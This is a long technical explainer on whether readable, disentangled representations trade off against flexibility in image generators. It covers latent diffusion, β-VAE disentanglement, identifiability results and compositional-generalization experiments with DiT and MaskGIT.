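# Readable and flexible representations in image generators: is there a trade-off?

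## What lies between the request and the pixels, and why there might be a trade-off

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, such as "a red cube to the left of a blue ball", into an image, which is an array of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Most commercial systems first produce one or more intermediate representations of the picture, and these vary widely in how easily a person can understand them. Anyone can follow a list of objects and their positions, but hardly anyone can interpret a grid of several thousand decimals whose values depend on training.

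People who would like more control over the image want to be able to read and change the generator's intermediate representation. But machine learning researchers have long worried that a model works worse when its designers dictate how it represents information. Whether that worry is justified for image generators depends on how they work, so this section explains that first.

### From noise to picture

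Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion and most of its successors. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image record detail that viewers don't notice. A model that works on raw pixels has to process all of that detail, and training the strongest such models took hundreds of GPU-days, so the researchers split image generation into two stages.

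The first half is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from $z$. Both are trained to make the rebuilt picture look like the original. The array $z$ is a bottleneck because it is the decoder's only information about the picture. Its numbers are called latents, and the space of possible arrays is the latent space. In *Generative modelling in latent space*, Sander Dieleman (2025) gives a typical example in which a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 8 numbers in each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 8,192, a factor of 24. A more recent generator, described in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), uses a coarser grid with more numbers per cell. It shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers per cell, which reduces the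 total by a factor of 12.

The second half is a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce new latents out of random noise. During training, the program takes the latents of a real picture, mixes in noise, and has the network work out what was mixed in. Rombach and colleagues had it predict the noise itself. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) sets out a newer variant, flow matching. With $x_0$ for the clean latents, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $\sigma$ for the noise level between 0 and 1, the mixture is

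$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

and the network has to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at $\sigma = 1$, gets a predicted direction from the network, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until $\sigma$ reaches 0. The first predictions are vague, because pure noise is compatible with any picture at all. Each step rules some pictures out. The Qwen Team's full model takes 40 steps, and a compressed version of it takes 4. The decoder then turns the finished latents into pixels in a single pass.

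Nothing so far would make the result contain a cube. That is the job of conditioning, the information that tells the generator what to draw. A text encoder, usually a language model that someone else has already trained, converts the request into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the diffusion network draws on this list at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each cell of the noisy grid yields a query vector, and each word yields a key and a value. The cell then takes in a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on words whose keys best match its query:

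$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The list need not come from a sentence. Rombach and colleagues also conditioned their models on boxes marking where objects should go.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats the autoencoder, text encoder and latent generator as three independent components. Many products now add a fourth before them. The Qwen Team, for example, put a separate language model before the text encoder to expand a short request into a long, structured one. Some generators skip the latents and work on pixels throughout. Dieleman judged in 2025 that these already worked well but took too much compute to run.

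### The cube and the ball in three places

A readable representation could sit in the conditioning, in the latent space, or inside the diffusion network.

In the conditioning, the plainest form is the sentence itself. A structured caption is more explicit. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, write theirs in JSON, a common text format for data, with some fields for the whole scene, some for each object and some for the relations between objects. A much shortened caption in that manner, with invented values, might run:

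```
{
  "scene": "plain table, soft light from above",
  "elements": [
    {"id": 1, "object": "cube", "color": "red",
     "box": [0.15, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70]},
    {"id": 2, "object": "ball", "color": "blue",
     "box": [0.60, 0.45, 0.85, 0.70]}
  ],
  "relations": ["1 is to the left of 2"]
}
```

Each box lists the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture. The table and the light weren't in the request; a language model has to make up such details before the generator can draw them. The image company Reve (2026) has built its product on a closely related form called a layout, a hierarchical list in which every element has its own location, size and description.

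In the latent space the same picture is Dieleman's 32 by 32 grid. With the box above, the cube covers about 8 by 8 cells, or 512 numbers. When researchers map latents of this kind to colours, they get something like a noisy, low-resolution version of the picture, which is why Dieleman calls latents "advanced pixels". A viewer could probably make out one blotch on the left and another on the right. But no single number stands for "red" or for "cube", and turning the cube green would mean changing hundreds of numbers together in the right pattern. A readable latent space would have, for example, one number for the cube's colour and another for its horizontal position. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

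The third place is the network's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer on the way from noisy latents to a prediction. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) studies these activations in a task much like the running example. The researchers trained small generators from scratch on grey images containing two objects, with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one set of models, the text encoder had no knowledge of language and gave each word a fixed random vector plus a marker for its place in the sentence. In the largest of these models, which had 144 cross-attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism), one head matches the relation word against positions on the canvas and produces a gradient that peaks where the first object belongs. It does this at the first step,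 when the canvas is still pure noise. A second head, two layers later, links the shape word to the marked positions. Cutting the first head off from the relation words lowered the share of pictures with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%, and cutting the second off from the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. In the running example, the first head would use "left" to mark the left of the canvas, and the second would link "cube" to that area.

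A model can also learn the same task in a way that is much harder to read. Wang and colleagues trained other models with T5, a pretrained language model, as the text encoder. These models arranged objects about as accurately as the others, but hiding the relation word from the diffusion network made little difference. T5 had already blended the relation into the vector for the second shape, so the vector for "left" was no longer the place to look for it.

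### Readable, editable, flexible

A representation is *readable* if a person or a language model can use it to predict what the picture will contain. It is *editable* if changing one part of it changes the matching part of the picture and nothing else. *Flexibility* is a property of the whole model. It is the range of pictures the model can make, including combinations absent from its training data. For example, a model trained on red cubes and blue balls, but no blue cubes, shows some flexibility if it can draw a blue cube on request. These three properties are often discussed together, but each can occur without the others.

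The prompts of Wang and colleagues are an example of readability without flexibility. A child could read them, but the model could draw only three shapes in two colours. In the T5 version, adding the word "the" before the second object cut the share of correct arrangements from 81% to 50%, even though the prompt's meaning hadn't changed and the shapes came out as well as before. According to Reve, which sells a rival format, large generators have a milder form of this problem: "Tweak a prompt, and the whole image changes."

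For editing without reading, the same small model serves again. The T5 vector for a shape word has 4,096 components, and nobody can tell from a printout of them where the object will go. Wang and colleagues subtracted from it a vector for "lower left" and added three times the vector for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. (To find those vectors, the researchers first had to fit a statistical model to the embeddings of many prompts, so a little reading came before the editing.)

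The internal representations of large image generators are usually flexible but not readable. Qwen-Image-2.0 can draw portraits, slides, comics and posters from instructions of up to a thousand tokens. But a person can't tell from its raw activations which of these it is about to draw, and no single activation controls any one thing in the picture by itself.

Successfully reading a model's activations does not guarantee control over the image. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They stress that knowing what a feature responds to does not establish that it can be used to steer the image. Structured captions offer better control. Chen and colleagues changed single fields, such as an object's position or material, and generated the image again. The edits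 took effect and preserved much of the remaining composition, but not all of it, so editability is a matter of degree.

### FID and CLIP similarity

Two measures recur in the experiments on all this. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. They passed both through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. For each collection they computed the mean of those activations, $m$, and their covariance, $C$, which captures how the activations vary together. With the subscript $w$ for the real pictures, the distance is

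$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets of statistics coincide. The score climbed steadily as Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise or black rectangles to photographs of faces.

FID does not take the prompt into account. Suppose half the prompts ask for a cube on the left and half for a cube on the right, and a generator reverses every one. The images as a whole have the same statistics as if every prompt had been followed, and so the same FID. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) criticises FID for this reason. FID can also mislead about image quality. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps. More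 steps generally gave better images, as scored by a model of human preferences. FID improved when the real images came from either of two face datasets, but got worse with three broad datasets of everyday images. A small difference in FID is therefore weak evidence on its own.

CLIP similarity measures how close two pictures are in meaning. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is at most 1. Two photographs of a red cube beside a blue ball should score high even if few of their pixels match.

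CLIP represents "left of", the relation in the running example, poorly. *ReCLIP* (2022) describes a test in which CLIP had to choose between two descriptions of a scene that differed only in whether they said "left" or "right". The difference had little effect on its scores. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP's vector for a caption keeps 94% of the signal about colour that a bare list of the caption's words provides, but 19% of the signal about spatial relations. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that CLIP's space cannot accurately represent locations and spatial relations at once.

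Most of this evidence concerns text or matching text to pictures, and comparisons between two pictures may be more reliable. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP's image vectors record which colour belongs to which object. High CLIP similarity between two pictures is therefore stronger evidence that the cube stayed red than that it stayed on the left.

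### The argument for a trade-off

The worry about readable representations can now take the form of an argument.

1. A readable representation consists of a limited stock of named, separable parts.
2. Models compose well only when training is free to choose the form of their representations.
3. Imposing named parts removes or distorts information that the model would have used.

Therefore, readability costs capability.

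The JSON caption illustrates the first premise. It has fields for the cube's colour and its box, but none for the scuff along one edge or the faint red that the cube casts on the ball, unless somebody adds them.

The second premise comes from the history of the field. Dieleman recounts that when deep learning rose to prominence, the dominant view was that learned features would replace handcrafted ones wherever possible, because stages that train together can adapt to one another. This more or less happened in computer vision and speech processing. On this view, a designer who reserves one number for colour and another for position is handcrafting features again, and the model will be worse at producing new combinations of attributes such as red, cube and left.

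The third premise is about information, and some of the best support for it comes from people who build readable formats. Chen and colleagues point out that the model is never conditioned on details the caption leaves out, even though they are in the pixels. According to Reve, no plain-text description, however detailed, is enough to reconstruct an image faithfully.

Given the first premise, either premise 2 or premise 3 is enough to reach the conclusion, the first because the model learns worse and the second because it has less to work with. Refuting only one of them would therefore not defeat the argument. The argument applies only to readable parts that a designer imposes, not to readable structure found in a model after ordinary training. It could also hold for the latent space, for example, but fail for the conditioning. The rest of the text tests the premises, beginning with the most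 literal attempt to give every part a name.

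## Disentanglement: one part of the representation for each factor

Disentangled latents, such as separate numbers for the cube's position and colour, are the most literal form of a readable representation. From about 2016, researchers tried to train autoencoders to find such representations without specifying the factors. They worked mostly on small synthetic pictures, and in their early models, better separation of the factors meant worse pictures. In February 2026, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* still listed that trade-off as a defect of earlier methods.

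Premise 3 holds only if the separation itself causes the loss. If the loss came only from the technique those models used, a better technique would remove it.

### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Under the strictest definition, axis-aligned disentanglement, each factor affects only one latent number and each latent number responds to only one factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses this definition, aiming for a mapping that aligns different factors with different coordinates.

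A looser definition requires only that each factor be separately controllable. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) bases this definition on the mathematics of symmetry. Moving an object and recolouring it are two kinds of transformation, and a representation is disentangled if each kind acts on its own subspace and leaves the others unchanged. A subspace may have several dimensions. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so a smooth representation of it needs two numbers, a sine and a cosine. Software could change these two numbers together to recolour the object without moving it, even though neither number alone specifies the hue.

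The last sense is statistical independence, which means that knowing one latent gives no information about the others across the whole data set. It depends on how often values occur together, so factors with distinct meanings can still be dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of hair length and gender, which are distinct concepts but are correlated in photographs of faces. Independent latents can also each be a mixture of several factors. Most early methods aimed at independence in the hope of getting axis-alignment, and much of the trouble described below comes from the difference between the two.

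### What a larger β does

The usual tool was the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder does not output a single value for each latent. It outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise level $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random draw, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, analysed a variant with one extra setting, $\beta$. Training maximises

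$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's noisy output for picture $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture. The prior $p(z)$ is fixed in advance, usually as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's output for this picture lies from the prior. For one latent it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln\sigma^2 - 1)$. This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and a latent with those values for every picture is pure noise and carries no information. To convey information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or shrink the noise, and both raise the divergence. Burgess and colleagues therefore treat the divergence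 as an upper bound on the information that the latents carry, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At $\beta = 1$ the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty on each nat.

This explains the blur. When the penalty on information is high, the noise grows until the outputs for different pictures overlap. The decoder then can't identify which picture to rebuild, so it minimizes its error by producing an average of the candidates. An edge that could be in any of several places is blurred across them.

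The separation is harder to see, so a small example may help. Suppose that pictures of a cube differ in position and brightness, which are independent standard Gaussian variables. Losing all information about position adds 100 units of squared pixel error, losing all information about brightness adds 4, and the two errors sum. A latent with noise level $\sigma$ carries $\ln(1/\sigma)$ nats of information and leaves a fraction $\sigma^2$ of the error uncorrected. The latents can carry at most 2 nats in total.

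With one latent for each factor, the best split gives 1.80 nats to position and 0.20 to brightness. Each factor then has an error of 2.7, for a total of 5.4. If the latents are instead the sum and the difference of the two factors, each divided by $\sqrt2$, both matter equally, so each gets 1 nat. This leaves 0.135 of each factor's error, for a total of $104 \times 0.135 = 14.1$. The mixed version has 2.6 times the error on the same budget because it can't record position more precisely than brightness. The noise is independent from one latent to the next, so precision can differ only between latents.

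To match the separated version's error, the mixed version needs 0.96 nats more. The objective multiplies that surplus by $\beta$, so the penalty for mixing is 0.96 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.8 at $\beta = 4$. But a larger $\beta$ also shrinks the budget. If the decoder assumes pixel noise with variance 1, the optimum for the separated version is:

| β | Nats for position | Nats for brightness | Error left |
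|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0 | 14 |

From $\beta = 4$ on, the representation drops brightness altogether, and every reconstructed cube has the same average shade.

Burgess and colleagues observed the same order of priorities on dSprites, a data set of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a model the true factors and gradually raised its information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. In a simpler test with a single blob, a standard VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four latents, while a model with $\beta = 150$ used two.

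The example depends on independent noise, and experiments support this. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2024) found that disentanglement on dSprites broadly rose with $\beta$ when the noise was independent across latents, but showed no clear trend when the encoder could correlate it. Simon and colleagues replaced the independent noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution and kept everything else the same. They measured DCI disentanglement, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor. On 3DShapes, a set of images of simple coloured rooms with one object in each, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The example also depends on the factors having unequal effects on the pixels. If the effects are equal, the separated and mixed versions tie, so Allen's proof for the linear case assumes that they differ.

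If a tight information limit causes the blur, loosening the limit late in training should bring the detail back. Burgess and colleagues tried this and got reconstructions that were hard to tell from the originals, with the factors still separate. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, objected that such schedules tend to lose the separation as information spreads into other latents. Allen later lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites and again got both sharp pictures and good disentanglement. So the schedule seems to be delicate, but the two goals are compatible at least on simple data. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) has one term in its objective for how much information gets through and another for how the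 latents divide it up, while the β-VAE has a single control for both. The β-VAE's blur is evidence of lost information, but it is weak evidence for premise 3, since a tight limit would blur an entangled representation too.

### The rotation that data cannot detect

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone can never single out the disentangled representation. The simplest case has two latents, $z_1$ for the cube's position and $z_2$ for its colour, both independent standard Gaussians. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

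$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the new pair has the same distribution and its members are also independent. A second decoder can rotate the latents back and then apply the first decoder. It produces every picture with the same probability as the first, so it's impossible to tell from any number of pictures which of the two models is the "true" one. But in the second model, raising $z_1'$ by 1 while holding $z_2'$ fixed raises the position by 0.71 and lowers the colour value by 0.71.

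The theorem covers any set of independent latents with a density, not just Gaussians. Infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. With uniform latents, for example, one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate them, and squeeze the results back into uniform latents. Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Real pictures may have structure that the right built-in assumptions can exploit, but someone has to supply those assumptions.

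The theorem, often cited as bad news for readable representations, also counts against premise 3. The separated and rotated latents contain the same information, since either pair can be computed from the other, and they yield identical pictures. Separating the factors therefore removes no information, provided that the factors cover everything in the picture. Photographs don't meet this condition. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that real data usually involves far more factors than the representation has dimensions, so each factor can't have its own number. The loss then comes from having too few parts, which is the problem premise 1 describes.

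Alongside the proof, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods, six strengths of regularization (the extra pressure towards independence) and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

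Nor could they find a way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that did best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% of the time if the disentanglement metric changed as well. Even independence proved slippery. Stronger regularization generally made the noisy samples less correlated, but for most methods it made the means more correlated, and the means are what people use as the representation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the metrics themselves differ systematically about what counts as disentangled. (The study also looked for benefits of disentanglement in later tasks, which belong with the question of new combinations.)

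These models were small, and nobody builds image generators from them today, but the theorem is still relevant. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) say that it makes choosing suitable built-in assumptions a central challenge of the field.

### Assumptions in the prior and the decoder

Mathieu and colleagues accepted the proof but disputed how much it ruled out. Besides matching the distribution of pictures, training a VAE forces neighbouring latents to stand for similar pictures, because the encoder adds noise. Two models that produce the same pictures can therefore still get different scores from the training objective. But they proved that if the prior is unchanged by rotation, as the standard Gaussian is, and the encoder's noise can rotate along with the latents, the β-VAE objective has the same value for every rotation, whatever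 $\beta$ is.

The proposed remedy was to change the prior. A latent with a larger prior variance than another can hold more information, and it tends to encode the factor with the larger effect on the pixels. On dSprites, Gaussian priors with unequal variances gave better disentanglement at the same reconstruction error, and learning the variances improved it further. A prior with heavier tails also helped, with a minor loss in reconstruction. This weakens premise 3, because the separation improved without a matching loss of detail. But the gain was an average over 100 networks per setting, and individual runs still varied widely.

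Another approach builds the assumption into the decoder's architecture. *Structure by Architecture* (Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2020) splits the latent vector into segments and feeds each to a different layer of the decoder. Early segments pass through many layers and can control complicated properties such as shape or viewpoint, while late ones pass through few and suit simple properties such as colour. The method uses no divergence term, so training does not push the model towards blurry pictures. On 3D-Shapes, the version with twelve segments of one number each reached a DCI score of 0.999, against 0.441 for a VAE, and it reconstructed pictures better.

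As a control that bears directly on premise 3, Leeb and colleagues also included an otherwise identical decoder in which every layer received the whole latent vector. Its DCI score was only 0.272, but its reconstructions were in some cases slightly better than the segmented model's. This small difference is about as clean a measurement as this literature offers of how much separation reduces reconstruction quality. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the unsegmented decoder gave the best reconstructions of all, and the segmented model achieved only partial separation. A quarter of its latent vector might affect facial features as a group, or colour and lighting as a group, but single numbers did not correspond to single properties.

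Simon and colleagues (2026) replace independence with the assumption that each factor changes the pixels in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by every other factor. In the example of position and brightness, the separated decoder satisfies this assumption, but the version rotated by 45 degrees doesn't, because its two directions of change are only about 23 degrees apart. Perpendicularity alone isn't enough in every case, so they also assume that every combination of factor values can occur. This excludes, for example, a square range of values turned on its corner, where the other latent can't vary when one is at an extreme value. Given both assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that the pictures determine the factors, up to their order and the scale on each axis, even if the factors are correlated.

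They tested this by training 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The models with the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data about as well as those without it, and only the constrained models recovered the factors. However, the data were constructed to satisfy the assumptions, and photographs often won't satisfy them. Painting the cube red and shining a red lamp on it change many of the same pixels in much the same way, so paint and lighting are far from perpendicular, even though a photographer would want to control them separately.

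### Paying with labels instead

Weak supervision uses a little extra information about the training pictures to distinguish the separated representation from rotated versions of it. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses pairs of pictures that agree on some factors and differ on others. For example, two pictures of the same cube in the same place, one red and one green, differ in only one latent in the separated representation but in both latents in the rotated one. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarises the resulting guarantee, which is that such pairs identify each latent up to a rescaling of its own axis.

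*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) shows that the guarantee depends on the kind of pair. Pairs that share a factor guarantee consistency, meaning that holding the latent fixed holds the factor fixed. Pairs that differ only in that factor guarantee restrictiveness, meaning that changing the latent changes nothing else. An editor would want both properties. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) proposes a version in which a user only judges whether two pictures are alike in some respect, and this improved disentanglement substantially.

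Supervision of this sort doesn't require the latents to carry less information, so it avoids the blur that comes with a large $\beta$. But somebody has to collect the pairs or answer the questions, and the method separates only the factors that they thought to vary. This is easy for a cube, but it would be hard even to define a matched pair for the mood of a portrait.

Jung and colleagues replace labelled pairs with a rule for recombining latents from two pictures. For attributes such as hair colour, the rule takes each latent from one picture or the other, never both. For objects, it may take any selection of latents from the two. Training rewards recombinations that a pretrained diffusion model rates as realistic and that the encoder can recover from the resulting image. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but it does need a designer to choose the rule and an existing, capable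 image generator.

### Separation in diffusion autoencoders

Recent work has moved to diffusion autoencoders, which replace the simple decoder with a diffusion model that rebuilds the picture from noise, guided by the encoder's output. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 25 times with different random seeds. The runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but very different disentanglement. Some learned to reconstruct early and separated the factors poorly, while others improved at both more gradually.

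Rasal and colleagues suspected that skip connections were hindering disentanglement. These connections carry fine detail from early layers of the diffusion network straight to late ones, so the network depends less on a well-organised representation. Removing them improved disentanglement but substantially worsened reconstruction, as expected if there is a trade-off. The researchers then replaced them with gates that start almost closed and can open during training. They also began training without the noisiest examples and phased them in over the first 32,000 steps.

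With both changes and ten tokens from the encoder, the average DCI score rose from 0.83 to 0.93 on Shapes3D and from 0.21 to 0.53 on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. It fell from 0.63 to 0.60 on a third data set, which has toy-like renderings of a robot arm. On Shapes3D, reconstruction did not get worse. A related version assigns parts of the representation to objects instead of attributes. On ClevrTex, a synthetic set of textured objects, it outlined the objects more accurately and reduced reconstruction error from 0.167 to 0.157 on a perceptual scale.

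Premise 3 is therefore not true in general for these models. The same architecture can reach similar fidelity with or without separated factors, and removing a shortcut entirely makes results worse, while delaying it does not. The evidence for photographs is more limited. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes, Rasal and colleagues improved the overlap between the model's object outlines and human ones from 47.2 to 49.1 on a 100-point scale. Their method separates objects but leaves each object's colour, material and lighting mixed together in its part of the representation.

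## Compositional generalization: what lets an image model combine concepts

Premise 2 of the argument for a trade-off is about compositional generalization, the ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in training. For example, a generator may have to draw a blue cube when its training images included blue objects and cubes but no blue cubes. Reconstruction scores can't test this ability, because an autoencoder receives the picture it has to rebuild as input.

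*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. The training data may include pictures of peacocks and pictures of rice, but none with both. If $S$ is the set of combinations in the training data, training pushes the model to match the true distribution of pictures for each combination in $S$. It puts no direct constraint on other combinations, so the model could draw anything for those. The model generalizes compositionally if it also matches the true distributions on some larger set. An important case is the Cartesian product, which contains every combination of the individual values found in $S$. Kong and colleagues prove that, in their model of how pictures arise, an image model can generalize to a new combination if each low-level interaction it needs has occurred in some training example. For a peacock eating rice, pictures of chickens eating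 rice can supply the interaction between beak and rice.

Interpolation is easier than compositional generalization. It fills in values between trained ones, such as a shade of red halfway between two shades the model has already drawn on circles. Following a long prompt is also a separate skill. A thousand-word description of a kitchen may contain only pairings that are common in photographs, while the four-word prompt "a peacock eating rice" could contain a new one. Outsiders can rarely check which combinations a commercial generator was trained on, so researchers who study compositional generalization mostly train small models on data they have built themselves.

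### Eight kinds of shape

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, introduced the design that later studies borrowed. Each picture shows one shape, which is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. That makes eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on four and tested it on the others:

| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | trained | trained |
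| Blue circle | trained | one change away |
| Red triangle | trained | one change away |
| Blue triangle | one change away | two changes away |

Each combination in the training data differs from the large red circle in at most one factor. The model can therefore learn the effect of changing each factor alone, but it has no examples of two factors changed together.

The model learned the trained combinations first. It learned combinations that differed from a trained one by a single factor at around the 20th pass through the data, and the small blue triangle at around the 40th. This last ability seemed to appear suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain that a picture is right only if its size, color and shape are all right, so the probabilities of getting each one right multiply. If a model gets each factor right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all three right in 51% of pictures. At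 95% each, it gets all three right in 86%.

The choice of training combinations mattered too. In one version, the only small shapes in the data were triangles. The model then drew small triangles when the label specified small circles, and fine-tuning on extra combinations did not fix this.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a model asked for an unseen combination of concepts early in training draws a neighbouring combination from its training data instead. It gets the concept with the larger effect on the pixels right first. Intervening on the model's internal representation produced the new combination well before the label alone did.

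### From DiT to MaskGIT, one change at a time

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, used the same grid to find out why some kinds of generator combine concepts and others don't. They began with two well-known designs. DiT, short for diffusion transformer, predicts the noise in a grid of latents, and its output is continuous, meaning that each number can take any value. MaskGIT has a fixed vocabulary instead. Its autoencoder, a VQ-VAE, replaces the vector in each cell of the latent grid with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so a picture becomes a grid of code numbers. In training, MaskGIT hides some cells and assigns a probability to every possible code in each of them. To generate a picture, it starts with all cells hidden and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. The two objectives are

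$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiT}} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MaskGIT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(k_i \mid k_{\text{visible}}, c)$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, $c$ the label, $M$ the set of hidden cells and $k_i$ the correct code for cell $i$. They treat near misses differently. DiT loses little by being slightly off. MaskGIT gets no credit for favouring a code that looks almost the same as the correct one, because to the objective the codes are unrelated categories.

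DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways at once, so Farid and colleagues added two existing models that lie between them:

| Model | Hides cells | Predicts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | no | noise in the whole grid | continuous |
| MAR | yes | noise in each hidden cell | continuous |
| GIVT | yes | a mixture of Gaussians for each hidden cell | continuous |
| MaskGIT | yes | a probability for each code | discrete |

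The main experiments used Shapes2D, a version of Okawa and colleagues' data with 1,500 pictures of each trained combination. The researchers trained a classifier, or probe, for each factor on all eight combinations. A generated picture counts as correct if every probe gives the intended value a probability above one half. That threshold could count ambiguous shapes as correct, but the probability exceeded 0.9 for 75.5% of MaskGIT's correct predictions and 90.7% of DiT's.

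DiT drew 97.3% of the trained combinations correctly, 99.0% of those one change away (level 1) and 96.9% of the small blue triangles (level 2). MaskGIT scored 85.6%, 52.4% and 0.7%. Picking one of the eight combinations at random would score 12.5%, so at level 2 MaskGIT was consistently drawing something else rather than guessing.

The tokenizer, or autoencoder, did not cause the problem. When Farid and colleagues trained DiT with a VQ-VAE instead of an ordinary VAE, it learned more abruptly and was more sensitive to the learning rate, but by the end of training it combined factors about as well. This evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds because, on Shapes2D, DiT received the VQ-VAE's vectors before they were rounded to codebook entries. In a test on synthetic videos of colliding objects, however, DiT used the codes themselves, converted back into vectors, and still generalized.

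MAR hides cells and still combined factors well, so hiding cells did not harm composition. Diffusion was not essential either. Replacing MaskGIT's code probabilities with Gaussians, as GIVT does, brought the big improvement, and moving from GIVT to MAR added less.

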